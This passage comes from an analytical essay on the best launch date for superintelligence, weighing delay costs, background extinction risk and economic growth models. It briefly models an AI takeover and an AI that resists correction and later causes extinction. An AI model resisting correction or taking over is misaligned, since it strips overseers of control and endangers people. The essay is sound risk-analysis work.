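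Launching superintelligence a little earlier, by an amount δt, moves the whole curve to the left. Suppose first that humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the last usable stars burn out. Moving the curve then removes a stretch of time at today's level, v(0), and adds a stretch of equal length at the final level, v(τ). The gain is

(v(τ) − v(0)) × δt

and a delay loses the same amount. The length of the future does not appear in this formula. An extra year at the end is worth the same whether it comes after a thousand years or a billion, but it is a much smaller share of the longer future. Dividing by the total gives

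c ≈ (v(τ) − v(0)) / (v̄ × τ)

If civilisation soon rises to a level far above today's and stays there, c is about 1/τ. For a future of a billion years, c is about one in a billion, which matches Bostrom's figure.

If progress brings about the end, an earlier launch also brings the end forward. Launching a year earlier then removes a year at today's level and adds nothing at the end. In an essay for the research group Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. A delay therefore loses nothing, and c is zero or slightly negative.

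Faster scientific progress would bring forward a war fought with some future weapon, but not a supervolcanic eruption. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. He complains that economists rarely ask, because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always more of it to bring forward. For the launch date, the answer determines whether the rate is near one in a billion or zero, and both rates favour waiting for as long as waiting still makes a launch noticeably safer.

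Raising the chance of survival, by contrast, raises the expected value of the entire future. Ord calculates that for a species with a million years ahead of it, reaching that future a year earlier is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

Superintelligence would be worth more than a one-year head start if it permanently sped up progress, but Ord argues that a breakthrough counts as a permanent speed-up only if it would otherwise never have happened. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first mostly gave humanity a head start. The same is true of superintelligence if someone will eventually build it anyway. However, a delay that became a permanent ban could deprive humanity of most of its future, and would then fit Bostrom's definition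 of an existential catastrophe.

Delay can also change how good a successful future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought article, disputes Bostrom's maxim, arguing that futures can fall between excellent and worthless. Decisions made around the arrival of advanced AI, such as who holds power or what rights digital minds have, could last for a very long time and make the future somewhat better or worse. More time to deliberate could improve these decisions. If c is one in a billion, a year of delay that made a successful future a millionth better would gain a thousand times what it lost.

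The effect can also go the other way. In the article's example, a world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioweapons but make all of the future 5 percent worse through authoritarian control. Accepting that government would leave 95 percent of the future's value, compared with an expected 99 percent without it. If a worldwide pause on AI needed a government like that, the damage could easily exceed the gain in safety.

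### How long the future has to be

Since c is roughly 1/τ, a low rate depends on expecting a long future. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can tell whether a present action will do good or harm a billion years from now, and that its expected impact by then is negligible. Ord treats extinction as an exception because nobody can recover from it, so its effects don't fade. But humanity might die out long before a billion years have passed. A commenter on the forum post *the discount rate is not zero* points out that a constant yearly risk of extinction would shrink the expected value of the far future by many orders of magnitude. A risk of one in 10,000 a year, for example, would leave humanity about 10,000 years on average.

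These objections raise the discount rate substantially, but it is still not high. The waiting times below assume a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Length of future that counts | Cost-of-delay rate, per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001% | 160 years |
| 1 million years | 0.0001% | 94 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 51 years |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 23 years |

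Schwitzgebel supports efforts to help people over the next several hundred years. Even someone who ignored everything beyond 500 years would have a rate only about a quarter as high as the one based on deaths among people alive today.

### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Bostrom's argument is a common defence of slowing AI among longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Barnett, who favours speed for the sake of people now alive, objects that the argument applies much better to asteroids than to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to settle other galaxies, whereas an AI that killed or displaced humanity would still exist and could settle them itself. If AIs can have experiences or preferences that matter morally, those galaxies could still fill with valuable lives. Preventing a takeover, or delaying AI to make one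 less likely, would then no longer have astronomical value.

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and new people replace them. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for its victims. But he thinks calling it astronomically worse than this usual turnover requires a special attachment to the human species, and utilitarians have traditionally counted well-being regardless of species. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness or cause great suffering, but says supporters of delay seldom make that case in detail.

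The launch formula can show how good AI successors would have to be. If a failed launch leaves a civilisation worth a share s of a successful one, the launch threshold rises to

p = c / [(c + r) × (1 − s)]

With c at one in a billion, a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait is 160 years if the successors are worth nothing, 138 years if they are worth 90 percent as much as a successful future, and 116 years if they are worth 99 percent as much. An immediate launch is best only if the successors are worth at least as much as a successful future, or fall short by no more than about one part in 20 million. Barnett's objection therefore fails if the successors are only nearly as good.

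One critic told Barnett that he had offered no evidence for his strong claim that AI and human civilisation would be equally valuable. Barnett replied that AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than human civilisation, and that we should suspend judgment. But suspending judgment doesn't make the two equal. Someone who thinks human futures are better by one part in a million should still wait 29 years, while someone who leans the other way has no impersonal reason to prevent a takeover. No one has evidence precise enough to establish such a small difference, which is a reason to be wary of choosing the launch date by this arithmetic alone.

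Critics have given three reasons to rate AI successors lower than human ones. The first is that AIs might have no experiences. Barnett answers that many effective altruists are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. Bostrom's figure of 10^38 lives relies on a similar idea. But Bostrom imagined computers simulating human brains, and an AI that works quite differently might not be conscious even if such a simulation would be. If there is a one-half chance that AI successors would not be conscious, they are worth at most half as much in expectation as human successors, unless conscious AIs would build a better civilisation than humans would.

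AIs might also care about the wrong things. One critic argued that future humans will share much of our biology and culture, and therefore many of our values, while AIs probably won't. Barnett replied that real AIs will learn from human data. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives some support to both positions. It counts an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe when the resulting future has almost no value, even if the AI keeps some humans alive. It also warns that human rulers may never work out what is valuable, or may not care, which makes a future under human control less valuable too.

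Finally, one can prefer that humans stay in charge. One critic said he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that people alive today have obligations to the next generations and no right to trade away their influence. Barnett compares people with this preference to nationalists who value the nation above the people in it. He is right that the preference adds a moral premise to impartial concern for well-being, but that doesn't make it mistaken.

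To show that people don't care much about the species as such, he asks them to choose between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive gets a century in utopia and then dies painlessly, and aliens inherit the Earth. In the second, everyone now alive gets two years of misery and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first. But that proves little about how much they value human survival, because the second future also gives everyone now alive a much shorter and more painful life.

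Barnett also doubts that anyone should take such a low rate literally. He would reject a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, even though the gain would be about 2,000 times the loss at a rate of one in a billion a year. That reduction would save about 82,000 of the people now alive in expectation, while about 310 million people would die during the five years. He thinks the far future is too uncertain to outweigh such a loss, and he favours discounting later benefits at least slightly. He would seriously consider supporting a pause if five years lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and two people in the same discussion expected a reduction of about that size.

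### What the 2003 paper says about existing people

If AI successors were as valuable as humans, the lives of existing people would still be at stake. In the first of two cases Bostrom considered, nobody alive when he wrote survives long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of those six billion lives, a disaster he judged similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view should treat existential risk as very important but not as the only priority, and should work on whichever problem they can best help with.

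In the second case, some people now alive might survive long enough to see the benefits, through superintelligence or a cure for ageing. Forecasts of technology are so unreliable, he argued, that nobody should put the chance below about 1 percent. Even a small chance could be worth an enormous amount if people kept benefiting from longer lives and greater mental powers. He admitted that it isn't obvious they would, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. If they would, people now alive have a strong interest in both safety and speed, because they have to avoid extinction and also live to see the benefits. When the two conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, but someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first.

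Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that trade-off for existing people. He originally planned to also analyse the best launch date from an impersonal perspective, but left this for future work that he says might never get done.

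## The view that the rate equals the danger of waiting

The impersonal rate of about one in a billion leaves out the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends humanity before any launch. For anyone who cares about the whole long-term future, such a disaster would destroy all of it, so its yearly probability belongs in the cost-of-delay rate and is far larger than anything else in it. Even a 0.01 percent chance per year is 100,000 times the loss from unused resources.

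### State risk and transition risk

State risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up every year. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is the danger of the change that ends that condition. A family in a house with bad wiring faces a state risk every night, and repairing the wiring carries a transition risk because a careless electrician might start a fire. For superintelligence, the transition risk is the launch risk, p(T). Waiting gives researchers time to lower it but leaves humanity exposed to the state risk for longer.

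McAleese adds up the state risks using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Natural pandemics add 1 in 10,000, and so do asteroids and other natural hazards. The total is about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

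McAleese worries far more about technologies that don't exist yet. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Together they come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, they add about 0.09 percent a year, roughly thirty times the state risks. Each is a transition risk and won't arrive evenly, but for someone choosing a launch date they act like a state risk, because each year of waiting brings some chance that one of them comes first.

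McAleese considers this the best argument for haste. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, it could guide humanity through the later transitions to other technologies. If it arrives late, humanity must face several of those transitions without its help and then face AI as well. But hurrying AI also leaves less time to make it safe. Slowing the other technologies would produce the same order of arrival without losing that time, though it would take a lot of international cooperation.

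### Binder's model

Damon Binder's 2021 model turns the two kinds of risk into a rule for choosing the launch date. Humanity realises its potential only if it survives the wait and the launch then goes well. If h is the background extinction rate, meaning the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first, the chance of both is

e^(−hT) × P(T)

The background extinction rate takes the place of the cost-of-delay rate, c, in the general condition, so waiting improves humanity's chances as long as

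P′(T)/P(T) > h

and the time to launch is when the two are equal. If h changes over the years, the condition uses its value at the moment of decision.

Binder's example has a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is 29 years. Humanity has about a 97 percent chance of surviving those years and then a 99 percent chance of a good launch. Its overall chance of success is therefore about 96 percent, compared with 80 percent for launching at once.

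The rule also limits how long any wait can be worthwhile. Even if safety research made success certain, waiting would be worse than launching today once the chance of surviving the wait fell below today's chance of success. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, that happens after 223 years. If the background risk never fell, extinction would eventually be certain, so even a launch with a 99 percent chance of failure would be better than never launching.

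Besides the simplifications behind the general condition, the model assumes that all successes are equally good and that success ends the background risk. A danger that superintelligence couldn't remove would exist whether the launch came early or late, so it shouldn't count towards h.

Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. Tripling the background risk to 0.3 percent a year raises the threshold for an acceptable launch risk from 0.9 to 2.8 percent.

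### Why some actors would launch sooner

Most governments and companies care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about the survival of humanity. A nuclear war could destroy a state without coming close to ending the species, so a government that fears one will use a higher h than humanity should. Suppose it puts the danger to itself at 1 percent a year. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, it will launch when the risk from AI falls to 8.7 percent, after 8 years instead of 29. If humanity's background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the early launch cuts humanity's chance of a good future from about 96 to 91 percent.

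People who care only about their own lifespan are an extreme case of this. Their h is their yearly chance of dying. For the average living person that is 0.76 percent, which gives a threshold of about 7 percent. The person-affecting threshold of about 6 percent is slightly lower because it also counts the years people live before the launch.

Binder concludes that publishing safety research could increase existential risk, because a new technique might lower the launch risk enough to satisfy a selfish actor but not enough to make the launch worth the risk for humanity. But this can't happen if there is only one selfish actor and safety improves steadily. If the risk stands at 12 percent and a published technique cuts it to 8, the government in the example launches at once, whereas without the technique it would have waited three years and launched at 8.7 percent. Publication does harm only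 if it lets the selfish actor launch before someone more careful does, or before an agreement that would have held it back.

### What people say they would pay for a year

In 2025, commenters on the LessWrong essay "Winning the power to lose" put numbers on this trade. One would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year's delay, all things considered. If the only harm from delay were the deaths during it, the same commenter would accept just 0.002 points.

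Someone who cared only about people now alive, and expected success to save all of them, would accept a risk roughly equal to the yearly death rate, about 0.7 percentage points, to avoid a year's delay. Accepting only 0.002 points therefore implies that an existential catastrophe is about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. This commenter gives most of the weight to the long-term future, but giving it full weight would mean a rate near one in a billion.

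A second commenter called 0.1 points very aggressive. They doubted that any government would knowingly accept that much extinction risk to get advanced AI a year earlier, and guessed that society's limit was closer to 0.01 points. The first commenter replied that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons, and that people may object more to speeding up AI when that adds 0.1 points of risk than to not slowing it down when that would remove 0.1 points. An existential catastrophe also need not kill everyone.

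The first commenter resolved most of the disagreement by explaining what the 0.1 points covered. They assumed that the United States, at least, was already taking strong action on AI safety and had gained many years of delay as a result. Each year of delay carried about a 1 percent chance of an outside shock, such as a war or a pandemic, that might leave worse people or institutions in charge of AI. If such a shock added 10 points to the launch risk, each year of delay would add an expected 0.1 points. The second commenter agreed that the figure made sense under those assumptions, having thought it covered only the benefits lost in a year of delay.

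In this argument, a shock matters if it lowers P(T), even if it doesn't cause extinction. That makes the danger of waiting larger than the background extinction rate, and also more dependent on politics. A shock could lower P(T) a lot if the world is handling AI well, but if AI is already in reckless hands, it might leave P(T) unchanged or even raise it.

Barnett, who argued for speed in the same exchange, thought that common sense was closer to 1 point a year than to 0.1. He pointed out that societies spend enormous sums on health care and hardly anything on preventing extinction. The first commenter answered that people also spend very little on defeating ageing, and seem to care much more about children and younger adults living full lives. Americans in their thirties die at a rate of about 0.25 percent a year, and halving that to allow for concern about children gives roughly 0.1. Barnett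 replied that much ordinary medicine, and even anti-smoking campaigns, in effect fight ageing, and the commenter partly agreed. We probably can't settle the question from spending habits, since people have never had the chance to get a cure for ageing by accepting a risk to everyone.

The table treats each figure as a cost-of-delay rate, with a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

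| Basis of the figure | Rate, per year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commenter, deaths only | 0.002% | 0.02% | 66 years |
| McAleese, state risks only | 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years |
| Second commenter, society's limit | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| First commenter with shocks; Binder's example | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Barnett, common sense | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

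### Getting through the dangerous years faster

Binder's example keeps the background risk constant until superintelligence ends it. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner let this risk change as technology advances. They conclude that faster progress across technology as a whole usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if it brings new dangers sooner.

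In their simplest model, each level of technology, A, carries a yearly hazard, δ(A). The total risk depends on how dangerous each level is and how long humanity spends there:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance of surviving for good is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all time. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level and runs half the risk there. If the hazard never falls far enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Going faster therefore either helps or makes no difference. Stopping makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the hazard then stays fixed above zero. The paper gives the example of returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again, and enough repetitions would presumably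 end in catastrophe.

This model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. The paper's second model does, because it adds a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. In that model, poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what these produce. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern in which pollution first grows with a country's income and later declines. Humanity has a chance of lasting in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

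In the paper's simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity's long-term chance of survival is about 65 percent. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or 1.1 percent of its value. This is about 0.11 percent for each year gained, almost exactly the hazard during the years skipped, which agrees with Binder's rule. But the falling hazard changes one of his conclusions. If humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving without superintelligence, never launching is better than a launch with a risk above 35 percent.

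All of this assumes that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. The paper shows that if protective tools and policies instead improve at their own pace, a large enough speed-up in the dangerous technologies can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

The models so far also include only state risk, which comes from having technologies rather than developing them. When development itself is dangerous, the effect of speed depends on how the yearly hazard responds to the pace. If doubling the pace doubles the hazard, humanity runs the same experiments in half the time and the total risk stays the same. The total rises if the hazard more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles. If a planner responds to the greater danger by spending more on safety, speed is more likely to help, but only to the extent that one precaution can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for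 new diseases covers every laboratory at once, for example, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

In their more guarded rewrite of December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk, and find that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, quotes their explanation of why there may be a limit. If the danger grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, faster growth adds transition risk, which past some point outweighs the reduction in state risk. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

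### When the technology is itself the danger

Launching superintelligence sooner is very different from speeding up all technology evenly. The years before launch expose humanity to other dangers, but they also give people time to do safety work. In Binder's example, where the launch risk is 20 percent, launching a year sooner avoids a 0.1 percent chance of some other catastrophe but gives up a 2.5 percent proportional gain in the chance of success, which is worth 25 times as much.

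The argument for speed still holds if safety research can make progress only by studying more advanced AI. Waiting at a fixed level of capability would then achieve little, and could even do harm if the systems already in use are dangerous. Moving ahead would bring both the dangers and the remedies sooner. Working from a January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a steady slowdown raises the total risk if safety research achieves nothing.

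Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, banning a risky production process is a safety measure that reduces consumption, and growth is good partly because it makes people willing to give up consumption for safety sooner. Holding back a finished superintelligence until it is safer would be a measure of this kind. Their argument counts against slowing science as a whole, but applies much less to the launch date of one system.

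A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who had advanced AI in mind, thought the case for speed fails if the peak of danger ahead is high enough. But if the danger is pure state risk and humanity has to cross the peak anyway, a higher peak makes it more important to cross quickly. The objection works if the peak is a transition risk that preparation can lower. The commenter proposed instead to flatten the curve by spending more on safety without cutting growth, which is compatible with the model.

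Other critics doubt that wealth will make people careful. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an earlier version of the paper, Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, where companies and governments fear falling behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner add that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises a danger, people may become willing to pay for safety too late.

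The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the earlier version because it made consumption the source of risk, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall. The 2024 version answers much of this objection because its hazard rises directly with technology. But it still assumes that spending on safety can reduce risk faster than new technology adds it, and nobody knows yet whether that is true for AI.

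### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who take extinction seriously will become more short-sighted, because the danger of waiting gives them a reason to want things sooner. In their model, people discount the future only because of the risk that nobody will be there to enjoy it.

Each year, humanity has a chance M of going extinct. If it survives, each person has a chance m of dying. Someone who cares only about their own consumption multiplies its value by (1 − M)(1 − m) for every year they have to wait, and doesn't mind which of the two risks would kill them. The head of a family who values descendants' consumption equally also counts births. At a birth rate b, the yearly factor is

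(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and leave 1 − M. This is because children can make up for a parent's death, but extinction would kill the children too. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare reaches the same factor in the long run.

The paper also considers a "selfish gene", which loses a whole copy when a person dies but gains only about half a copy when a child is born, so births offset only part of individual mortality. The next table assumes a death rate of 0.76 percent, an extinction risk of 0.1 percent, a constant population, and births that offset half of mortality for the gene.

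| Whose point of view | Yearly discount |
|---|---|
| An individual who cares only about themselves | 0.86% |
| A gene | 0.48% |
| A family or a planner for all humanity | 0.1% |

The first and last rows differ for the same reason that the person-affecting and impersonal views do. The planner's rate is low because the planner treats a new person's consumption as a full replacement for that of someone who has died. On a person-affecting view, it is not a replacement, because the dead person gets nothing from it. The rate includes extinction risk in every row.

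When people raise their estimate of M, they discount the future more heavily, so investments that pay off later look less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction. The paradox is that seeing more danger gives people less reason to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why governments neglect pandemics, climate change and AI risk.

The argument is sound for a danger that nobody can change, because such a danger makes it less worthwhile to remove other dangers. With a constant extinction risk of 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and with 0.1 percent about 1,000. Removing a separate, one-off risk of 1 percent would then save one expected year in the first case and ten in the second.

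But deciding when to launch superintelligence means deciding how much danger to accept. If people learn that the launch risk is 50 percent rather than 20 percent, the best wait in Binder's example grows from 29 years to 38, because waiting reduces that risk. If they learn that the background risk is 1 percent a year rather than 0.1 percent, they launch after 8 years, at a much higher launch risk. Even then they are trying to prevent extinction, since a successful launch ends the background risk.

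People can also reduce the background risk directly, by guarding against pandemics or making war less likely. With a starting launch risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, they have more reason to do so when the background risk is high, which is the opposite of what the paradox implies. If the launch date is always the best one for the current rate, halving a background risk of 0.1 percent a year raises the overall chance of success from 96.2 to 97.8 percent. Halving a background risk of 1 percent a year raises it from 84.4 to 89.0 percent, a gain about three times as large.

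Growiec and Prettner make an exception for this. People who believe that a measure will lower the risk of extinction can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. Growiec and Prettner's examples include pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. The paradox therefore arises only if people see the danger but don't believe that anything they do will reduce it.

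## What economic models of growth and extinction risk imply

A successful launch would probably make people much richer as well as longer-lived. Economists have asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the wealth alone, and their answers range from far below 1 percent to almost 100 percent. Most of that range comes from their assumptions about how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and little of it from their assumptions about the speed of growth.

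Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, which plays the same role for income as γ did for years of life in Bostrom's model. When a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the value to them of one more dollar falls by θ percent. If θ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If θ is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. These shrinking gains add up to a finite total, so even unlimited wealth can't lift well-being above a ceiling. The ceiling exists whenever θ is above 1, and most estimates from people's behaviour suggest that θ is.

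### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. The planner decides how many years to run it. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, people consume the same amount every year from then on.

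Let g be the growth rate, δ the extinction risk for each year the AI runs, and C consumption per person. A year of life at that level of consumption provides well-being u(C), and death counts as zero. Running the AI for another year adds g × C × u′(C) to the value of every later year, where u′(C) is the value of one more dollar. It also brings a chance δ of losing all of u(C). The planner should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when

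u(C) / (C × u′(C)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The usual US estimates value a 40-year-old's remaining life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Population and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

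As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. With annual growth of 10 percent and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. How long this takes depends on θ.

| θ | Years of running the AI | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
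| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is five, which is already below six, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of θ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and with θ at 1, doubling the assumed risk changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

The rule also implies that poorer people gain from AI at higher levels of risk. With θ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. The first person gains from switching the AI on if the risk is below 4 percent a year, and the second only if it is below about 0.8 percent. Most of the world is poorer than the United States, so a planner for all of humanity would accept more risk than the table suggests.

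### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, a planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. AI either raises growth to 10 percent or causes a singularity, which here means that consumption immediately becomes unlimited. It may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

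| θ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With θ at 2, well-being has a ceiling, so unlimited wealth is worth hardly more than fast growth. On a scale where a year of life today scores 6, the ceiling is 7. Reaching it would add 1, while extinction would forfeit all 7, so a planner would accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1 percent.

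The ceiling on gains from higher income doesn't apply to longer lives, because a second century of life can be as good as the first, while a second million dollars helps a person much less than the first. In the model, the planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent death rate. Halving the death rate cuts the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. That would justify an extinction risk of up to 25 percent, even without extra growth.

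The ceiling may not be fixed. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post that extends the model, relays Philip Trammell's objection that infinite wealth buys a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and devices to buy. If superintelligence kept inventing things worth having, it would raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it. Doubling the ceiling would raise the 7.1 percent limit to 54 percent.

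The benefit of longer lives also depends on whom the planner counts. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, and Jones assumes that the birth rate stays the same when deaths fall, so the population grows. If births fell enough to keep the population constant, this planner would gain nothing from longer lives, because the same number of people would be alive at each date. But the formula also describes a single selfish person who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying. That person benefits from living longer whatever happens to births.

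Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. When Jones lowers the discount rate far enough, the limit on acceptable risk for a singularity with θ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the planner gives great weight to a larger population that lasts for ever.

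### The 0.28 percent limit

Jones considers only a catastrophe that strikes as soon as the AI is in use. *The Economics of p(doom)* also allows for later ones. It gives a probability p₁ that an AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ that its goals conflict with human interests, in which case everyone dies. An AI with good goals may still resist correction later, with probability p₄, and cause extinction when circumstances change or unforeseen side effects build up. The chance of doom is

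p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Someone who puts every step at one half gets 19 percent. Without a takeover, AI causes no extinction in this model, but growth doesn't explode either, because slow human decisions limit it.

In their main case, Growiec and Prettner set θ at 1.5 and the discount rate at 3 percent, with growth of 30 percent a year after an AI takeover and 1.75 percent without one. If extinction happens either immediately or never, developing the AI is worthwhile only when the risk is below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but the paper's table and discussion of results give 0.28.) If extinction is certain but comes later, development is worthwhile only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If an AI that resists correction would kill everyone after 50 years, the chance of getting such an AI must be below about 1.2 percent. If the yearly extinction risk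 keeps rising with consumption, the planner never develops the AI.

The first three results are equivalent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future. Everything after year 50 makes up 22 percent, so a 1.2 percent chance of losing it reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 0.28 percent. This planner would therefore give up at most 0.28 percent of that value to have the economy grow by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent.

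That is surprisingly little, because the paper values a year of life so highly. It sets well-being at zero when consumption is at subsistence level, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. That figure looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. At Jones's consumption level, that is $17 million, compared with the $250,000 he uses.

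The next table keeps the paper's discount and growth rates and replaces its value of life with Jones's.

| θ | Value of a year of life in the paper, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk in the paper | Highest acceptable risk if the value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Much of the paper's extreme caution at higher values of θ therefore comes from an implausible value of life. Higher values of θ still imply more caution, since the last column falls from 59 to 8 percent. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the decision may be made by a few political leaders or company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks. In their model, someone with a θ of 1 would go ahead at a risk of 45 percent.

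### From 0.28 to 97 percent

Bostrom compared launching now with never launching and found that launching now would give people now alive a longer life on average at any risk below 97 percent. Both limits apply to the same choice, launching at once or never, so changing the assumptions one at a time can show how to get from one limit to the other. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

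| Change | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's main case | 0.28% |
| Value a year of life at six years of consumption | 16% |
| Count only people now alive, who die at 2.5% a year | 16% |
| Let success extend their lives to 1,400 years | 54% |
| Stop discounting later years | 98% |
| Ignore income and count only years of life | 97% |

The most important difference is whether success brings extra years of life or only extra income. Even at the paper's very high value of life, giving people now alive Bostrom's longer lifespans would raise the limit from 0.28 to 44 percent. With θ at 1.5, a year of life that has a value of 6 can never rise above 8, so wealth can improve a year by at most a third, while longer lives can multiply the number of years by 35.

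Curvature matters much less once lives get longer, because a person could care little about extra income and still want many more years of life. In the fourth row, changing θ from 1 to 2 lowers the limit from 78 to 50 percent. When only income grows, the same change lowers it from 59 to 8 percent. Bostrom also allows for curvature, which lowers his limit from 97 to 93 percent, but he applies it to extra years of life rather than extra income.

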